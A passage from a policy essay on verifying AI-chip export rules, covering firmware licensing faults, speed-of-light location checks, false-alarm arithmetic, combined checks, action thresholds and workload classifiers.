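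Both methods need a chip that can still accept new firmware. If the chip crashes before it can do so, someone has to reach it another way. In a cluster of 16,384 chips, with eight to a server and 15 minutes of work on each server, ten technicians would need more than two days of continuous work. CrowdStrike's customers could fix a crashed cloud machine more easily by detaching its virtual disk, attaching it to a healthy machine and deleting the file there. An AI chip's firmware sits in memory on its own board, so there may be no equivalent.

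Designers could include a simpler backup version of the firmware that starts when the main version fails. The backup would also have to enforce the licence, or limit the chip to installing repairs. Otherwise an owner could crash the main version on purpose and run the chip on the backup.

### What would settle the point

O'Gara and colleagues list operational impact as an open challenge for on-chip mechanisms. The 1 in 100,000 error rate in the calculation above is an assumption, which a trial could replace with a measurement. A cooperative operator could run licensing firmware for a year in a mode that records each refusal without stopping the chip. In that time, a cluster of 16,384 chips would complete about a million renewals. If none were wrongly refused, and errors were independent, the operator could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1 in 340,000.

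The trial should also record ordinary hardware faults on the same cluster, so that operators can compare how often licensing and hardware faults stop work. If licensing caused only a small fraction as many stops as hardware faults, it would be hard to keep objecting to it on the grounds of random errors.

Engineers would learn much less from a quiet year about faults that hit every chip at once, since a certificate with nine years left would work throughout. They would have to cause those faults deliberately on a test cluster. They could set the clocks past the certificate's expiry date, send out a rule with blank fields, and cut the power to every server while the licence service was down. For the central layer, they could switch off admission control for an hour during a busy period and count the delayed jobs and the replacements that Kubernetes rejected. With the policy set to "Ignore",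 they could also count the forbidden jobs still running the next day.

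## How many false alarms are worth one missed violation?

A test like that would show a regulator how many permitted jobs the check delayed and how many forbidden jobs it let through. Engineers can often reduce one number by accepting more of the other, so someone has to decide how many delayed jobs to accept to avoid one missed violation. Location checks are a good first case because the speed of light puts a firm limit on one of the two errors.

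### What a fast reply proves

Engineers call the server that times a chip's signed reply a *landmark*. Its location is known, and the signal travels there and back, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply that arrives over fibre 10 milliseconds after the request can't have come from more than 1,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious regulator would use that speed and set the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

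Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a landmark server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A 3-millisecond reply from a chip in Johor, just across the strait, would therefore show that the chip isn't in Shenzhen.

A slow reply proves much less. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Johor on a line that is congested or routed through another country. Congestion and detours can only add time, so a landmark can repeat the challenge and keep the fastest reply, as Alpay and Alpay do in their program for checking rented chips.

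A proxy, a computer that passes messages on, adds to the signals' travel time. This weakens the objection by Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that an owner could route the signals through one. If a chip in Shenzhen replied through a computer in Johor, it would seem further from Singapore than it is. To fake a fast reply, the smuggler would have to put the chip's signing key in the Johor computer. Hoefer is right that an owner could also disable the check, and the regulator would then have to decide how to interpret the missing reply.

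*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an owner could also use "dark fibre", a private cable without other people's traffic, to get replies back faster than usual for the distance. This could fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one that uses the speed of light to calculate only the maximum distance.

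The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only for a chip that replied in under a millisecond. A chip in Ho Chi Minh City, more than 1,000 kilometres to the south, would always fail that test, even if its owner were honest. The regulator could solve this by putting another landmark in Ho Chi Minh City. The number of false alarms therefore depends partly on how many landmarks the regulator is willing to pay for.

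Alpay and Alpay tried the calculation on a rented chip, using its true location and 11 false ones around the world. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. Of the 169 measuring points that responded, one recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which was impossible given its recorded distance from the chip. They attributed this to a wrong entry for the measuring point's location, and their program discarded the measurement by looking for the place that fitted the most measurements.

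### Comparing the methods

IAPS estimates that timing can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method. That is often precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. GPS can be accurate to 3 metres, but satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and an owner can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

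Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compared a wider range of methods. Jacob Feldgoise, one of them, explains the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable:

| Method | Did it meet all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Yes |
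| Timing replies from the chip | Yes |
| Mail-in inspections | No |
| Video inspections | No |
| Inventory management tools | No |
| GPS | No |
| Estimating location from the networks a chip connects to | No |

None of the methods that failed was secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that passed. In every scenario, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspectors did.

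A simulation can't measure how often a real network would delay an honest chip's reply. But the result held across every combination of assumptions, so it would probably still hold if some were wrong. Feldgoise still says that timing has serious limitations, and CSET recommends adding a small number of inspections.

The method already works on at least some existing chips. Transformer mentions a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, and CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, also points to H100 prototypes. Chip companies want it validated at global scale first. That is reasonable, because a prototype can show that a chip can sign and return a challenge, but measuring false alarms requires thousands of chips on ordinary networks.

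IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is very little compared with the price of the chips, but following up on the alarms could easily cost more than the system itself.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 100 of them. The check flags 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has published measured ones.

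A check that catches 95% of diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise mostly false alarms if few chips were diverted. Among 100,000 chips, 100 of them diverted, it would flag 95 diverted chips and 999 others. Only about 9% of the 1,094 alarms would be real, even though the check would classify about 99% of chips correctly. If each alarm led to a $2,000 inspection, following up one round of checks would cost about $2.2 million.

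The result depends heavily on how common diversion is:

| Diverted chips per 100,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |

The bottom row may be closer to the worldwide average. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which is about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. But the average isn't much use here, because the risk probably varies widely. Chips in a large American company's own overseas data centre are probably much less likely to be smuggled than average, while chips sold through a new reseller in a third country may be much more likely to be. An alarm from the reseller's chips should therefore worry a regulator more. IAPS recommends that chip companies start with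 chips at particularly high risk of diversion, which would also make a larger share of the alarms real.

The regulator also has to specify the period that a false-alarm rate covers. If 1% of compliant chips failed the check each day, and the failures were independent, 97% would fail at least once in a year. It would be better to flag a chip only if it had sent no fast reply for a week. Congestion usually clears within that time, but a chip in Shenzhen can never send a fast reply to Singapore. The remaining false alarms would mostly come from lasting causes, such as a badly routed line or a chip still in its box. A smuggler would gain a week, but that matters little for a chip that may work for years.

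Alarms also tend to come in groups. If one bad line slowed every reply from a building with 999 chips, investigators would have 999 alarms but only one problem. IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips that have something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company. This would also help them identify real violations. If 95 chips from one shipment were slow while other chips in the same building replied quickly, a congested line would be an unlikely explanation.

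A single alarm is therefore useful for deciding where to look. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) similarly treats a location verification result as an early signal for investigators, not proof. But the number of investigators is limited. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), BIS was already struggling with its existing checks in July 2026, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

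### Adding a second check

A central service could check the same chips by other means, for example by comparing each site's electricity bills and customs records with the number of chips it claims to have. Suppose this second check also has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's.

If the regulator acts only when both checks flag a chip, the chance of catching a diverted chip is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance of wrongly flagging a compliant one is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the regulator acts when either check flags a chip, the chance of missing a diverted chip is only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, but the chance of wrongly flagging a compliant one rises to about 2%.

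| Rule | Diverted chips caught, of 100 | Honest chips flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Both checks must flag the chip | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Either check is enough | 99.75 | 1,988 | 5% |

Requiring both alarms misses about five more diverted chips than the timing check alone but removes 989 false alarms, which is a very good tradeoff. It need not add much work either, because the central service only has to check the 1,094 chips that the timing check flagged. Accepting either alarm catches about five more diverted chips than the timing check alone, but adds about 200 false alarms for each extra chip caught. That would make sense only if missing a diverted chip were very harmful.

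Combining signal timing with customs records is promising because the two checks fail for different reasons. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), US authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 who was accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with documents for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore. False documents like these might get past a customs check but wouldn't make a signal travel faster, while a congested line in Johor could delay the signal but wouldn't change the customs records.

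Much of the benefit disappears if the two checks share a cause of error. Suppose half of each check's false alarms come from a fault in software that both use. Both checks would then wrongly flag the same 0.5% of honest chips. Requiring both alarms would leave about 500 false alarms instead of 10, and only 15% of alarms would be real. If every false alarm had a shared cause, the second check would remove none of them.

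A network failure could also make both checks raise false alarms. If the central service needed regular reports from each site and a site's only cable failed, the timing check would get no reply and the central service would get no report, so both would flag the same compliant chips. A wrong entry for a landmark's location could also trigger both alarms if both checks relied on that landmark. The correlated outages at Google and CrowdStrike are a reason to expect faults like these.

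Shared keys cause missed violations instead, because a stolen signing key could defeat both the timing check and a central registry that identifies the chip by the same key. If stolen keys caused half of each check's misses, accepting an alarm from either check would miss about 2.6 of the 100 diverted chips, ten times as many as if the checks were independent.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of a stored key. A thief who copied the key would still need to imitate the chip. In small tests, their method recognised up to 100% of the chips it had measured before. That is encouraging, but a perfect score on, say, 100 chips is consistent with a true error rate as high as 3%, which would mean 3,000 misidentified chips in a registry of 100,000.

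### How sure to be before acting

Suppose the probability that a flagged chip is really in violation is *p*. If the regulator acts, it risks a false alarm. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F, where C_F is the cost of acting against an honest user. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_M, where C_M is the cost of missing a violation. Acting is cheaper when *p* × C_M is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_F, which simplifies to:

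*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed violation to the harm from a false alarm. If a missed violation is nine times as bad, the regulator should act when *p*, the probability of a violation, is above 1/10, which means accepting up to nine false alarms to avoid one missed violation.

The ratio is different for each action, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. The costs in this table are illustrations, with the cost of one missed violation set at 1:

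| Action on a flagged chip | Cost if the user is honest | False alarms worth accepting to stop one violation | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator to explain | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Send an inspector | 0.02 | 50 | 2% |
| Refuse the chip's next job | 0.11 | 9 | 10% |
| Disable the chip | 4 | 0.25 | 80% |

Emailing a query takes someone a few minutes. Disabling a chip during a training run can stop the other 999 chips in a 1,000-chip job, and the owner may need weeks to get the chip working again. A regulator might disagree with these figures, but under almost any figures, disabling a chip would require at least as much evidence as emailing a query.

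After a single timing alarm, the probability of a violation is 9%, which justifies a query and an inspection but is just below the threshold for refusing a job. After alarms from two independent checks, it is 90%, which would justify disabling the chip. If the two checks shared half their false alarms, the probability would be only 15%, so the regulator could refuse the chip's next job but shouldn't disable it. For a chip that passed the timing check, the probability is about 0.005%, too low even for a query.

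The formula assumes that the action works, but a query alone stops few smugglers because they can lie. It is still a good first step because the answers help separate real alarms from false ones. Suppose 80% of honest operators could produce a convincing explanation, such as a telephone company's record of a cable fault, and 10% of dishonest ones could fake one. After the queries, about 200 false alarms and 86 real ones would remain, and the share of real alarms would rise from 9% to 30%. The regulator could then refuse new jobs to the chips behind the remaining alarms while it sent inspectors.

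This creates a problem for a chip that applies the country rule by itself. It can't check customs records or call the operator, so it may have to take the harshest action based on a single check. With 95% detection and 100 diverted chips in 100,000, disabling a chip after one alarm would meet the 80% threshold only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1 in 4,200, instead of 1 in 100. Waiting a week for a fast reply might get the rate that low, but nobody has shown this.

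The penalty could also be milder. IAPS describes a "region lock" that would disable a chip completely if nobody could verify its location, and a weaker version that would slow its connections to other chips until the owner explained. Printer makers use region locks on ink cartridges, but wrongly rejecting a cartridge does very little damage. Mobile networks' refusal to connect phones on a central list of stolen handsets is closer to disabling a chip, but a phone is normally listed because someone reported it stolen, which is much stronger evidence than a slow reply.

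A missed violation also does more harm under some rules than others, and the harm is greatest when weights are stolen because nobody can recover them. A developer that considers losing its weights 10,000 times as bad as delaying one customer's job should withhold the key whenever the probability of a violation is above 0.01%, even though almost every refusal would then be a false alarm. For the customer limit, an operator can usually let a doubtful job begin while staff check the ownership papers.

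### Who pays for a mistake?

The formula works only if whoever applies it counts the harm from both missed violations and false alarms. Regulators have a reason to set the threshold too low, because they get the blame for a missed violation, while a false alarm harms the hospital or biotechnology company that is wrongly blocked. Operators have a reason to set it too high, because they earn money from the job and most of the harm from a violation falls on others.

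Hoefer expects honest companies to bear most of the burden of the Chip Security Act, including reporting false positives, while smugglers find ways around it. The concern about honest companies is fair, given 999 false alarms for 95 real ones. The claim about smugglers is less convincing, because they can't get around the timing check just by using a proxy.

Hoefer also points out that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. Even a perfect location check would find no violation in either case, which is a reason to check customers as well as locations.

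Requiring a regulator to compensate operators for wrongful stops is one way to make it weigh the harm from false alarms as well as from missed violations. If it owed 24,000 chip-hours of rent for wrongly disabling a company's 1,000 chips for a day, it would probably look for a second source of evidence before acting. Compensation would be harder to arrange between rival countries, because each could claim that its own chips had been used within the rules.

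With a fixed threshold, smugglers also know what they can get away with. If operators could explain away three missed replies before an inspector came, a dishonest operator would use all three. Inspectors should therefore also check a random selection of chips that have never raised an alarm. These inspections would also show how many violations the other checks miss.

### Recognising a forbidden job

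Some rules, such as the US exemption for commercial recommendation systems, depend on what a chip is doing. A *workload classifier* is software that tries to identify the type of job from measurements such as power use, memory use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data.

Researchers have reported classifiers that are about 95% accurate on data from users who aren't trying to disguise their work. This may not be as similar to the location check's result as it sounds, because accuracy can be a misleading measure. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were forbidden, software that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

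Suppose instead that the classifier caught 95% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flagged 5% of permitted ones. It would flag 95 forbidden jobs and 4,995 permitted ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. At the costs in the table above, an operator could justify asking the customer a question, but not quite an inspection, and certainly not cancelling the job.

The rates would probably be worse against someone who wanted to hide. A customer can change how a program uses a chip, though a smuggled chip can't reply faster than light. The customer could add pauses to a training run, mix it with other work or send meaningless data to make the network traffic look different. Evading a classifier this way would waste computing time, possibly a great deal of it. Nobody has established how often classifiers catch people who use these tricks.

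There is even less evidence for power readings, for which Ansari could still find no published false-alarm rate. Adding a power meter to a classifier may not help much either, because a climate simulation could cause errors in both. Their errors would be correlated even if different companies built them and they shared no software, keys or cables. It would be better to pair the classifier with a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's contract or an attestation that the chips started an approved program.

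### The error rates to publish

The most useful figure for location checks would be the share of compliant chips that send no fast reply in a week, reported separately by country and type of network. A worldwide average could hide a country with few landmarks where most chips failed. Operators would also need to know how many chips failed together, because 1,000 isolated failures take far more work to investigate than 1,000 caused by one bad cable.

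Measuring the detection rate requires someone to try to cheat. With the owners' agreement, a government could move 300 chips to another country without telling the verifier, and let a team of engineers use any trick to hide the move. If the verifier caught 285, its detection rate would be 95%, and the regulator could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 92% and 97%. The engineers should also report what each successful trick cost, because a trick that costs more than the chip is worth to a smuggler isn't much of a threat.

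The publisher should report how often each pair of checks flags the same honest chip. With 100,000 honest chips and a 1% false-alarm rate for each check, independent errors would lead both checks to flag about 10 of the same chips. If they both flagged 500, the checks would share a cause of error, and a regulator shouldn't disable chips just because both checks flagged them.

Classifier developers should stop reporting a single accuracy figure. They could publish the false-alarm rate for each kind of permitted work, including climate simulations and large recommendation systems, and the detection rate against people paid to disguise a training run. The computing time wasted by the disguise would also matter, because a customer who had to rent twice as many chips might reach the limit anyway.

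Nvidia could probably produce the first figure soonest, since Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips. Inspectors would have to visit a random sample to check whether the chips were where their operators said. Otherwise Nvidia might count a diverted chip as a false alarm.
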